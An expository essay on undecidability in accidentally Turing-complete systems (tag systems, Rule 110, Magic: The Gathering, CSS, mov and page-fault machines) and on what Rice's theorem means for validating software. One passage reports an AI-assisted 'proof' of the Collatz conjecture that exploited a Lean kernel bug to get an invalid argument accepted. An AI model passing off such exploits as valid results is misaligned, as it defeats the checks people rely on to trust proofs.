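# Undecidable behaviour in accidentally Turing-complete systems, and its consequences for validation

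## Turing machines, undecidable questions and what validation asks

Computability theory is the mathematical study of which questions an algorithm, a fixed mechanical procedure, can answer. It developed in the 1930s around problems in logic, but its negative results also apply to systems that nobody built as computers, such as the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) described positions, reachable with tournament-legal decks, in which the rules force every remaining move of both players. The first player wins if a computation that the cards encode eventually stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever. No algorithm can determine, for every such position, which outcome will occur.

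In such a game position, nothing that matters is hidden, random or up to the players. Somebody who knows the rules and can see the table can work out each move in turn, but there is no general method for finding out how the game ends. This should worry anyone who has to vouch for a system, such as an engineer who signs off a file reader or a motor controller. The engineer is also making a forecast, that the system will never do a certain thing, and complete knowledge of the design does not guarantee a method for making it.

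### Turing machines

The model behind such results is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He based it on a person calculating on squared paper, with finitely many possible states of mind and finitely many symbols to write. The machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, a finite rule table determines from the current state and scanned symbol what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. If Q is the set of states and Σ is the set of symbols, the table is a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q. Modern versions add a halting state, in which the machine stops.

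De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives a very small example:

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |

On a tape of 0s, where 0 is also the blank symbol, this machine writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. It never scans a 1, so it needs no rules for doing so. Another of De Mol's machines adds two numbers and then halts. It represents n as a row of n + 1 ones, so the input for 3 + 4 is four ones, a 0, and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right to the separating 0 and changes it to a one, then moves back, erases one more and stops. The eight remaining ones represent 7.

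A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit. These assumptions are deliberately generous, so if a Turing machine cannot compute something, no ordinary physical computer can either. Concluding that no algorithm can compute it also requires the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective procedure" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that the arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. Most computer scientists accept the thesis.

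A rule table is a finite piece of text, so Turing could encode it. He wrote state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C. The first rule in the table above becomes DADDRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns this rule into 31335311, and a whole machine into one long number. Turing then designed the universal machine, a single fixed machine that starts with the description of any other machine on its tape and reproduces that machine's run. It looks up the rule that matches the other machine's current state and symbol, writes out the resulting configuration (the tape contents, head position and state), and repeats. The program and its data are stored on the same tape as the same kind of text.

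A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can simulate every Turing machine. Building one universal machine inside the system is enough to prove this, because a universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description given as input. Churchill and colleagues used a universal machine with only two states and 18 symbols. A system is accidentally Turing-complete if it is Turing-complete although its designers did not intend it to be programmable.

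### The halting problem

A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly, and undecidable if no algorithm can. Whether a number n is prime is decidable, because an algorithm can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides it. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps is also decidable, because an algorithm can run the program for that many steps and see. The definition refers to families because any single question, such as whether one particular program ever stops, is trivially decidable. Either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which.

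The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. In *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out the usual proof by contradiction that the problem is undecidable.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Programs are text, so a program can serve as input to another program, or to itself.
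3. Use H as a subroutine in a new program q. On input p, q runs H on the pair (p, p), which amounts to the question whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for the pair (q, q), then q loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", then q stops, and H was wrong again.
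5. H has no other output available, so it fails on (q, q). That contradicts step 1, and no such H exists.

Patching H by storing the right answer for q does not make it a decision method, because the patched version is a different program, and step 3 applied to it yields a different q on which it fails. The proof does not establish how often a candidate goes wrong, so a halting checker could be right about a great many programs that people care about and still not meet the definition of a decision method.

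Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol. His machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The self-referential argument about halting appeared in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially" proved the halting problem undecidable, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

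### Reductions and one-sided answers

Most undecidability proofs use a reduction, which is a mechanical translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. To reduce halting to printing, we take any program p and input x, and choose a symbol that p never uses, say a star. We then write a new program that does exactly what p does on x, except that it prints a star just before stopping. The new program prints a star if and only if p halts on x. A method for solving the printing problem would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

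To show that a problem is undecidable, one has to translate the halting problem, or another problem already known to be undecidable, into it. A translation in the other direction does not show this. For example, one can translate "is n even?" into the halting problem by writing a program that stops if n is even and loops otherwise, but evenness is still easy to decide. The proof of the card-game theorem translates a machine into a position that Alice wins exactly if the machine halts. The same method proves Rice's theorem, which states that every non-trivial behavioural property of programs is undecidable. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written.

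An algorithm can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but if the program never stops, the algorithm never gives an answer. A family of questions is semi-decidable when an algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". A machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat the same steps forever, and a program that records past configurations can detect this. The difficulty, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, lies with computations that neither stop nor repeat. The machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 is one example, since it moves to a fresh square at every step. Its rule table shows that it never halts, because the table contains no halting state, but no such inspection settles every case.

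No procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one existed, it could be run alongside the program, alternating one step of each. Eventually either the program would stop or the procedure would report that it never will, which would decide the halting problem.

This asymmetry complicates validation, because much of what people want from a system is that it never does certain things, such as crash or send out the private key. A long enough search through inputs and running times will find a failure if one exists, but no general procedure can confirm the absence of failures for every system that has none.

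The central problem in Turing's paper, whether a machine prints digits forever or prints only finitely many, is strictly harder than halting. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide it. For example, a program might search for pairs of primes that differ by two and print a digit for each pair it finds. Watching the output can't confirm either answer, because any digit may be the last and another may still appear after a long wait. For programs in general, no other method can confirm either answer in every case where it is correct. The requirement that a server always eventually answer the next request has the same logical form.

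### What a checker would have to do

Verification means establishing by analysis or proof whether a system has a stated property. Validation is the broader task of showing that a system can be relied on, whether by verification, testing or checks on its inputs. In its strictest form, validation requires a correct answer for every input. A million passed tests are evidence about the untested inputs, sometimes good evidence, but they do not prove that the answers for those inputs are correct.

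A checker is a program that takes a system, or an input before it reaches a system, and approves or rejects it. The checker is sound if it never approves anything that lacks the required property, and complete if it approves everything that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. People want a checker that is both sound and complete and always finishes.

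No checker for an undecidable property can be sound, complete and certain to finish. If a system has the property, such a checker would approve it, because the checker is complete. If a system lacks the property, the checker would finish without approving it, because it is sound and always finishes. The checker would therefore be an algorithm that decides the property, and no such algorithm exists for an undecidable property. Adding a third output, "don't know", does not help, because a checker that gives this output for a system with the property has failed to approve it and so is not complete.

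Any two of the three virtues are available for the property "this program halts", as some crude checkers show:

| Checker | Sound | Complete | Always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for 1,000 steps; approve only if the program has stopped | yes | no | yes |
| Run for as long as it takes; approve when the program stops | yes | yes | no |
| Run for 1,000 steps; approve unless a configuration has repeated | no | yes | yes |

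The halting theorem is about all programs, so its limits do not always apply to a single product. They do apply if the product is Turing-complete and the question is which inputs are safe to accept. Davis's version of the problem fixed one machine and varied only its starting configuration. Hamkins and Nenu explain that this version is no easier when the fixed machine is universal, because the input can carry any program. So no filter that always finishes can approve exactly those inputs on which such a product will stop.

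The impossibility applies only to a checker that must handle the whole undecidable family. A designer who restricts the family, for instance to programs whose loops run a fixed number of times, may get a checker with all three properties. Real computers also have finite memory, so whether their programs halt is decidable in principle, and the difficulty is the time and memory needed to decide it.

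Complexity theory ranks decidable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of that length. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. NEXP is like NP but with exponential certificates and exponential checking time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Each class contains the one before it, but not every class is known to be strictly larger than the one before. For example, whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. Undecidable problems are outside all five classes, because no limit on time or memory that an algorithm could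 calculate in advance is enough to solve them.

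## How simple systems turn out to be general-purpose computers

Undecidability matters outside programming because systems other than programming languages can also be Turing-complete. A system needs very little to qualify. Its memory must be able to grow, its updates must depend on the memory's contents, and it must be able to keep updating for as long as a computation takes.

A system whose memory can't grow must eventually stop or repeat itself, and an observer can find out which by running it long enough. If a system allows only a fixed number of updates, every run stops. If its updates ignore the stored data, it performs the same operations on every input and can't follow an if-then rule. Even a system with growable memory, unlimited updates and updates that depend on stored data isn't necessarily universal. For example, a machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever has an endless tape, uses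 its state at every step and never stops, but it can't compute anything else.

One way to prove that a system is Turing-complete is to show that it can simulate another system already proved universal. This is often easier when the known system is simpler than a universal Turing machine. The proof needs an encoding that turns each configuration of the known system into a configuration of the new one, and an argument that the new system's rules lead from each encoded configuration to the next, perhaps after many steps. The encoding has to be simple and mechanical, since otherwise it might do the computation in advance, in place of the new system.

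Proofs of this kind form chains. One of the most useful starts with Turing machines, goes through tag systems, which rewrite strings, and ends with Rule 110, which updates a row of cells.

### Tag systems

Emil Post published tag systems in 1943. A tag system has a finite alphabet, a number m, and a rule that assigns a string to each symbol. At each step, it reads the first symbol of the current string, deletes the first m symbols, and appends the string assigned to the symbol it read. It stops when fewer than m symbols remain.

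Take m = 2 and the rules a→bc, b→a, c→aaa. Starting from aaa, the first four steps are:

| String | First symbol | Delete | Append | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | a | aa | bc | abc |
| abc | a | ab | bc | cbc |
| cbc | c | cb | aaa | caaa |
| caaa | c | ca | aaa | aaaaa |

If a row of n a's stands for the number n, the system has turned 3 into 5. Continuing by hand gives 8, 4, 2 and 1. The system stops there, after 24 steps in all, because it can't delete two symbols from a string of one. These numbers follow the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Liesbeth De Mol devised this tag system, as Cook (2009) notes in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*.

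Whether the starting number is odd or even determines which symbols the system reads and which it skips, so it needs no symbol for "odd" or "even". If it starts with 2k a's, it deletes them in pairs and writes k copies of bc. It then reads each b, skips each c, and ends with k a's. If it starts with 2k + 1 a's, one a remains after the first k steps. The next step deletes that a and the first b, and writes another bc. From then on the system reads the c's and skips the b's. Each of the k + 1 c's adds three a's, but the last c is deleted along with one a, so the total is 3k + 2, which equals (3n + 1)/2 for n = 2k + 1.

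The Collatz conjecture states that this system stops for every starting row of a's. It was still open at the start of December 2026. *Up or down at every integer* (Vasilyev, 2026) treated it as unproved in November, and on 1 December theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain. Lech Mazur released a partial result in September, which states that a positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n ordinary Collatz steps. ProofAtlas presents this result with a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

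In July 2026 the conjecture briefly seemed to have been disproved, when Ramana Kumar published a formal argument, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The argument was invalid and exploited a bug that made Lean's kernel, the part of the program that makes the final check on every proof, unsound. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was fixed one hour after it was reported. The release notes for Lean (2026) say that a malicious program could have used it to get any theorem accepted.

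The Collatz conjecture is an open problem, but it is trivially decidable in the technical sense because it is a single question. By contrast, Vasilyev notes that questions about the whole family of generalised Collatz maps are undecidable. These maps can use other multipliers and choose among them by the remainder that a number leaves on division. Yet some close relatives of the Collatz map are tractable. If the odd numbers that leave remainder 9 or 15 on division by 16, which make up one integer in eight, are roughly halved instead of increased, then every starting number provably reaches the cycle 1, 2.

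Falling out of step also lets tag systems imitate Turing machines, as John Cocke and Marvin Minsky showed in 1964. Suppose a machine's tape holds only 0s and 1s. We can read the part to the left of the head as a binary number, with the units digit next to the head, and write it as a run of that many identical symbols. The part to the right becomes a second run in the same way. When the head moves right, the left number doubles and gains the digit just written, while the right number halves. The remainder from the halving is the symbol that the head scans next. A tag system can double, halve and tell odd from even, and it keeps track of the machine's state by using a different set of letters for each one.

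This encoding can need about a million symbols to represent twenty cells of tape, so the tag system takes exponentially longer than the machine it imitates. Cook attributes this to the tag system keeping no record, from one step to the next, of which symbol it has just read, so it can hardly detect the order of symbols. In 2006 Neary and Woods found a more complicated encoding that avoids the exponential slowdown. With either encoding, a method for predicting whether tag systems stop would solve the halting problem. Proofs about language models use a close relative of the tag system, the lag system, for the same purpose.

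### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is an array of cells that all update at once, each according to its own content and that of its neighbours. Rule 110 works on an infinite row of 0s and 1s. A 0 turns into a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, a 1 turns into a 0 if both neighbours are 1s, and every other cell stays as it is. *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) lists the eight cases:

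| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110, which gives the rule its name.

Cook proved that this rule is universal. A tag system has to look up a rule for each symbol, which is awkward to arrange in a row of cells, so Cook first simplified it into a cyclic tag system. This has only two symbols, Y and N, and a fixed list of strings called appendants, which it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its current string and, only if that symbol was Y, adds the current appendant to the end. It then moves to the next appendant, whichever symbol it deleted.

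To translate the Collatz system above, we write a as YNN, b as NYN and c as NNY. The list of appendants begins with the translations of bc, a and aaa, which are NYNNNY, YNN and YNNYNNYNN, and continues with three empty strings. The starting string aaa becomes YNNYNNYNN. Its first Y coincides with the first appendant, so the translation of bc is added to the end, and the two Ns skip the next two appendants. The second YNN coincides with the three empty strings, so it is deleted and nothing is added. After these six steps the string is YNNNYNNNY, the translation of abc, as in the first row of the run above.

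Rule 110 has a regular background pattern, which Cook calls the ether, and small disturbances called gliders travel through it at fixed speeds. When gliders collide, they pass through one another, vanish or turn into other gliders, and the same kind of collision always has the same result. Cook used clusters of gliders as symbols. A stretch in the middle of the row holds the current string, and an endless stream from the right repeats the list of appendants. When the front of an appendant reaches the next symbol of the string, a Y lets the appendant through and an N destroys it. A second endless stream, from the left, carries clusters called ossifiers, which turn the appendants that got through into new symbols of the string.

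The spacing has to be exact. Each appendant's length must be a multiple of six for the collisions to work, which can be arranged by padding the list with Ns and empty strings. The ossifiers must be far enough apart to avoid hitting the string by accident. Cook gives an explicit recipe for turning any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row from which the sequence 01101001101000 will eventually appear if and only if the machine halts. So no general method can predict whether that sequence will ever appear in a system whose cells follow a table with eight entries.

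The starting row is highly idealised, because it is infinite and must hold patterns that repeat forever on both sides of the middle. A random starting row makes Rule 110 produce intricate patterns but no particular computation. The construction also does not work for every cyclic tag system. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) restricts it to "admissible" systems in admissible starting configurations, although these systems include a universal one.

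One can in turn build a Turing machine that imitates Rule 110. Cook gives one with only two states and five symbols, which is possible because the machine only applies the rule's eight cases to an ever wider stretch of tape. Its input, however, is far longer than the original program. The complexity is now in the input rather than the machine, so reading a short rule table carefully does little to establish what the system will do.

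Other people then encoded Rule 110 in other systems to show that those systems were Turing-complete. Gwern Branwen's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* includes encodings in SVG, a format for images made of lines and shapes, and in web-page style sheets. Cyclic tag systems, which the proof for Rule 110 relied on, can be used in the same way. A second catalogue, *Unexpectedly Turing-complete*, lists one that Andrew Gierth wrote in the database language SQL in 2009.

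### Magic: The Gathering

The rules of Magic do not define adjacency, so Churchill and colleagues had to make a tape out of creatures. Each creature has a toughness, and it dies when its toughness falls to zero. On the tape, toughness shows a creature's distance from the head. The creature with toughness 2 is the square under the head, a creature with toughness 3 is one square away, and so on. Green creatures are to the left of the head and white ones are to the right. A creature's type represents the symbol on its square, from Aetherborn for symbol 1 to Sliver for symbol 18.

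The rule table consists of copies of two cards that create a new creature whenever a creature of a certain type dies. Other cards change the types and colours named in the text of these copies, giving 36 edited copies, one for each of the 18 symbols in each of the two states.

1. Alice has to cast a spell that takes 2 off the toughness of every creature until the end of the turn. Only the creature under the head dies.
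2. Its death triggers the one rule card that matches its type. The card creates a new creature with toughness 2, whose type is the symbol to write and whose colour gives the direction of the move.
3. Alice has to cast a spell that adds 2 to the toughness of every tape creature of that colour.
4. Alice has to cast a spell that takes 1 off every creature for good. The side of the tape that the head is leaving has now moved one square away, and the other side has moved one square closer, so a neighbouring creature has toughness 2.

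Churchill and colleagues switched between the two halves of the rule table using phasing, a game mechanism that makes cards vanish and reappear on alternate turns. A step usually takes four of Alice's turns, so the same half is active when the next step begins. When the machine has to change state, the step takes only three turns, so the other half is active. The tape can grow because a marker at each end creates a copy of itself one square further out whenever the head reaches it.

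Neither player can interfere. One card forces each player to cast a random card from their hand at the start of every turn, and Alice only ever has one card in hand, which then goes to the bottom of her deck. When the machine halts, a rule card gives Alice a blue creature, blue being the only colour she lacked. Two turns later she has to cast a spell that wins the game for a player with a creature of every colour. Churchill's earlier version, from 2012, needed four players and worked only if they all accepted every optional effect.

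Besides their theorem about who wins, Churchill and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine in general whether two strategies for playing Magic are equivalent. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) adapts the position so that players have decisions to make. They choose numbers in successive rounds, and the machine then searches for a solution to a polynomial equation containing those numbers. Working out who can force a win then involves statements of the form "for every number there is a number such that...", with any number of alternations. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide all of these statements.

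In principle, a player could set the machine up on the first turn of a tournament game with a 60-card deck and the right draw, but the unlimited supply of creatures and time is unrealistic. A less obvious assumption is that the next position can always be computed from the rules. Churchill and colleagues had to require players to write any number they choose in binary. Otherwise, when a card rewards the larger number, players could compete to name it, and no algorithm can always decide who won. They conjecture that this restriction is enough but have not proved it, because a proof seems to require checking more than 20,000 cards.

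Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, found a universal machine in a second trading card game. Once the player has assembled the right cards, the construction and the entire computation fit into one turn. A loop of card effects gains three units of one resource and four of another on each pass, so the player never runs out of either. The rules do not force the moves, so Dalaklis and Fields prescribe a strategy for one player and assume an opponent who scores on schedule and otherwise does not interfere.

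Prescribing a strategy makes it hard to tell whether the game or the player is doing the computing. For example, the outcome of the strategy "run machine M on input w, and concede if it halts" is undecidable in any game that lets players concede, including noughts and crosses, but the player does all the computing. Dalaklis and Fields exclude such cases by requiring each action to depend only on the state of the game. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether applying such a strategy for a single turn will win. This result is weaker than the theorem about Magic, where the position determines every move.

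### Style sheets, slides and type checkers

CSS is the language that describes how web pages look. A style can depend on the state of other elements on the page, and Branwen reports that this is enough to build logic gates and Rule 110. Older CSS constructions need a user who keeps clicking the mouse. A Turing machine that Tom Wildenhain built in 2017 from linked PowerPoint animations, without macros, also needs a user, who always clicks on the only active trigger.

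Such users make no decisions, and a mechanical finger could replace them. They supply the repetition, one of the three ingredients, while the page or the slides supply the logic. Branwen thinks these cases are less satisfying for that reason, though the objection seems no longer to apply to CSS. As of February 2026, CSS apparently needs no outside clock in Chrome, and somebody has built an x86 processor in it. Unlimited memory remains an idealisation, because a finished page or slide deck has a fixed number of cells and a longer computation may need a larger file.

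In Java, generics are types that take other types as parameters, such as a list of strings. Before a program runs, the compiler that translates it must often check whether one type is a special case of another. One check can require further checks of the same kind, and a programmer can arrange the types so that the chain of checks imitates a Turing machine. *Unexpectedly Turing-complete* lists this subtype checking as Turing-complete on its own. The type checker acts as the computer and, given unlimited memory, may run forever before the program itself starts. C++ templates have the same power. Arch Robison wrote in 2001 that the C++ standards committee realised only later that it had created a functional programming language that runs during compilation.

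### Computing with page faults and copies

x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, are meant to be programmable, but some of their parts are accidentally Turing-complete by themselves. One example is the instruction mov, which only copies data between the processor and memory. A program can use mov to test whether two stored numbers, x and y, are equal. It writes 0 into the memory cell with address x, writes 1 into the cell with address y, and then reads cell x. If the cell contains 1, the numbers are equal. The program can then use the result as an address to select which of two values to copy next, which amounts to an if-then rule.

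The processor goes through a list of mov instructions only once, but a single jump from the end back to the beginning makes it repeat the list. The method is practical enough that people have used it to play the video game Doom, as Branwen mentions.

Page faults allow computation without ordinary instructions. The processor's memory management unit uses tables to translate a program's addresses into physical ones, and it raises a page fault if it finds no valid entry. The processor then stores a record of the fault and switches to the handler specified in another table. Storing the record lowers a pointer by a fixed amount, and if the pointer has no room left, a different fault occurs, with a different handler. The hardware can therefore count down and branch depending on whether the counter has run out.

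In 2013, Bangert and colleagues arranged the tables so that each fault leads to the next, turning this mechanism into a computer with one compound instruction. Once a program has set up the tables, the processor computes without executing any of the program's code. Security researchers call such an unintended computer a weird machine. Both constructions assume unlimited memory, but a real processor's fixed-length addresses can distinguish only a finite number of cells.

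### Surprising cases, warning signs and near misses

Not every accidentally Turing-complete system is surprising. Branwen is not surprised when a configuration format, a text editor or a game with a scripting language turns out to be Turing-complete, because such tools tend to accumulate features until they can compute anything. Mechanical computers made of dominoes or Lego don't surprise Branwen either. The catalogue also doesn't count Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, because John Conway chose its rules for their complex behaviour. The surprising systems have parts that seem to have nothing to do with computing, such as mov, page faults, or coloured tiles that must match along their edges. Branwen admits that people will draw this line in different places.

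The catalogue is useful mainly for its warning signs that a system may be Turing-complete. Search-and-replace features, abbreviations and templates are one sign, because a tag system is little more than repeated substitution. An automatic testing tool once sent roff, a 43-year-old document formatter, into an endless loop by exploiting its string substitution rules. Anything that updates according to its neighbours, such as a spreadsheet cell or a pixel, may contain a cellular automaton. Other signs are logic gates and operations whose running time is hard to predict in advance, since it may depend on the data.

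Christopher Langton had a sharper test for moving patterns in cellular automata. A pattern may be a Turing machine if it can encounter its own earlier output; otherwise, its memory is limited to its internal states. Langton applied this reasoning to a simulated "ant" that walks over a grid, turning according to the colour of each square and flipping that colour. He suspected that the ant could act as a Turing machine, and a proof followed 14 years later.

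Some systems that look Turing-complete fall short. The compression features of the JPEG XL image format can express Rule 110 in 50 bytes, but the format appears to divide images into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side so that a computer can decode them in parallel. This severely limits what any automaton inside can compute. The Unix commands find and mkdir, used together, can run Rule 110 only up to a width chosen beforehand. Fonts have rules for substituting one character shape for another that come close to a tag system, but some font software forbids a rule to trigger itself and some imposes a maximum depth. Branwen concludes that nearly any sufficiently complex system will turn out to be Turing-complete unless its designers take care to prevent it. A list of successes can't show how often that happens, because few people publish failed attempts to build a computer out of something.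 The near misses do support the idea that designers can prevent it, since a fixed limit on size or depth was enough each time, even in JPEG XL, where the designers only wanted faster decoding.

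## How undecidability passes to questions about behaviour

People who validate a system usually want to know whether it gives correct answers, ever reveals a password, or does the same job as the version it replaces. They seldom ask whether it halts, but a single theorem shows that their questions are also undecidable for programs in general. The theorem, which *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) attributes to Henry Gordon Rice, has a short proof by reduction from the halting problem.

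### Rice's theorem

On each input, a program either stops with an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, one that may have no value for some inputs. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on this function, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

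*Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) works through one case, whether a program halts on at least one input, before stating the theorem. The general proof uses the same method. It takes a machine M and an input w, where the question is whether M halts on w, and builds a new program around them.

1. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that LOOP lacks the property.
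2. The property is non-trivial, so some program G has it.
3. From M and w, write a new program N. Given any input x, N first sets x aside and runs M on w. If that run ends, N discards the result, runs G on x, and returns whatever G returns.
4. If M halts on w, N computes the same function as G, so N has the property. If M runs forever on w, N never gets past its first stage, whatever x is. It then computes the same function as LOOP, so N lacks the property.
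5. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w, for every M and w. No such algorithm exists.

If LOOP has the property, we choose a G that lacks it, and the same construction works with the answers swapped.

The translation writes N down without running M, so it always finishes. But anyone deciding whether N has the property must find out whether the first stage ends, even if the property seems unrelated to halting.

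A shop might want its pricing program to have the property "never outputs a negative number". LOOP has this property because it outputs nothing. Let G be the program that always outputs −1. Then N never outputs a negative number if and only if M never halts on w. No procedure can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, so none can confirm this property for every program that has it. The same holds for any non-trivial behavioural property that LOOP has, including all those of the form "never outputs such-and-such".

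The theorem also covers comparison with a reference program. For any program R, the property "computes the same function as R" is behavioural and non-trivial. A company that owns a correct program therefore has no general method for checking that a rewrite computes the same function.

### Questions outside the theorem

The length of a program's code is not a behavioural property, because a programmer can add useless instructions without changing the function it computes. The state of a machine after 100 steps on a given input is not a behavioural property either, because two machines can pass through different states while computing the same function. Both properties are easy to decide, the first by counting characters and the second by running the machine for 100 steps.

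Some questions that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches line 500 of its code depends partly on how the programmer laid out the lines, so the question isn't behavioural in Rice's sense. But we can rearrange any program so that it reaches line 500 just before it stops, and at no other time. The new program reaches line 500 if and only if the old one halts, so this reduction from the halting problem shows that the question is undecidable.

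The theorem also assumes a language that can express every program, including N. If a designer allows only programs that always halt, "halts on every input" becomes a trivial property, since it holds for every program in the language. N also can't be written in that language, because its first stage might run forever.

### Why accidental computers need their own reductions

Even though Rule 110 and Magic: The Gathering are Turing-complete, it doesn't follow that every interesting question about their behaviour is undecidable. The proof above treats every member of the family as a program with inputs and outputs, and it combines M and G into another member. A row of cells in Rule 110 has no designated input or output, and "run this row, then behave like that one" has no obvious meaning. Arguments that apply Rice's theorem to neural networks can have the same gap.

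Universality provides a mechanical way to turn any Turing machine M and input w into a starting configuration of the system. An undecidability proof also needs an event in the system that happens if and only if M halts on w. No algorithm can then determine from every starting configuration whether that event will happen. Computer scientists call this a reachability question, meaning a question about whether a system ever enters a given set of states from given starting states.

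Cook's result about Rule 110 has this form, where the event is the appearance of the sequence 01101001101000. The sequence 01 would not have worked as the event, because the repeating background already contains it. Whether a pattern will ever appear can therefore be undecidable for one pattern and trivial for another on the same rows.

Many other questions about Rule 110 are easy to answer. Whether a cell will hold a 1 after t steps depends only on that cell and the t cells on either side of it, so we can compute it. A row that has a leftmost 1 will never become all 0s. The 0 just to the left of that 1 turns into a 1 at the next step, and the same thing happens at every step after that.

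In the Magic positions that Churchill and colleagues built, no algorithm can always tell whether Alice wins or the game is a draw, but the answer to "will Alice's opponent win?" is always "no". To show that this second question is undecidable for Magic as a whole, somebody would have to design other positions, in which the opponent wins if the simulated machine halts, and check that the cards allow them.

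Mathematicians have found the same unevenness outside games. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, describes two questions about lists of matrices, which are square grids of whole numbers that can be multiplied together. One is whether multiplying matrices from a list, in any order and with repeats allowed, can produce a matrix of all zeros. Paterson proved this undecidable for 3 × 3 matrices in 1970, and later work showed that it remains undecidable even for lists of only seven such matrices.

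Yet an algorithm can decide, for the same lists, whether the matrices have only finitely many different products. It uses a computable limit on how many different products a list can have if it has finitely many. The algorithm computes longer and longer products. If no new products appear at some length, the collection is complete and therefore finite. If the number of different products exceeds the limit, the collection is infinite. Both questions are about what repeated multiplication produces, and nothing in their wording suggests that only one of them has an algorithm.

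### Questions that no search can settle

Some undecidable questions still allow a search that can confirm one of the answers. One example is whether a program halts on at least one input. We can search in rounds, running the program in round k for k steps on each of the first k inputs. Finishing one input before starting the next could fail, because the program may run forever on the first and halt on the second. With rounds, if the program halts on any input, we will eventually find that out, so the question is semi-decidable.

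If one search can confirm a yes answer and another can confirm a no, alternating between them decides the question. In 1961, Hao Wang hoped to decide in this way whether a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane with the colours of touching edges matching. If the set can't cover the plane, there is some finite square it can't cover, and a search will find it. Wang conjectured that any set that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern, which a second search would find. In 1966, however, Robert Berger reduced the halting problem to the tiling question, so no such method exists. Some sets of tiles must therefore cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern, and Poonen shows one with 13 tiles.

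Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder still, because no search can confirm every correct "yes", and none can confirm every correct "no". Two reductions prove this. We again start from a machine M and an input w.

- Write a program that takes a number n and runs M on w for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the program loops forever; otherwise it stops. This program halts on every input if and only if M never halts on w. A procedure that confirmed "halts on every input" would therefore confirm that M runs forever.
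- Write a program that ignores its input, runs M on w, and then stops. This program fails to halt on some input if and only if M never halts on w. A procedure that confirmed "fails on some input" would again confirm that M runs forever.

Turing's question of whether a machine prints digits forever is closely related to whether a program halts on every input. We can run any program on input 0, then 1, then 2, and print a digit each time it halts. The digits go on forever if and only if the program halts on every input. With a device that solved the halting problem, we could check each input in turn and find one on which the program never halts, if there is one. If there is none, the search would go on forever, so it could never confirm that the program halts on every input.

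| Question about a program | Can a search confirm "yes"? | Can a search confirm "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Is its code shorter than 1,000 characters? | yes | yes |
| Does it halt on input w? | yes | no |
| Does it halt on at least one input? | yes | no |
| Does it never output a negative number? | no | yes |
| Does it halt on every input? | no | no |
| Does it always give the same output as a reference program that always halts? | no | no |

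The result in the last row improves if we already know that the new program also always halts. We can then run both programs on one input after another, and any difference will eventually show up. A proof of termination is therefore useful even to somebody who cares only about correct outputs, because it at least lets testing find every error, which no search could otherwise guarantee.

### One question or infinitely many

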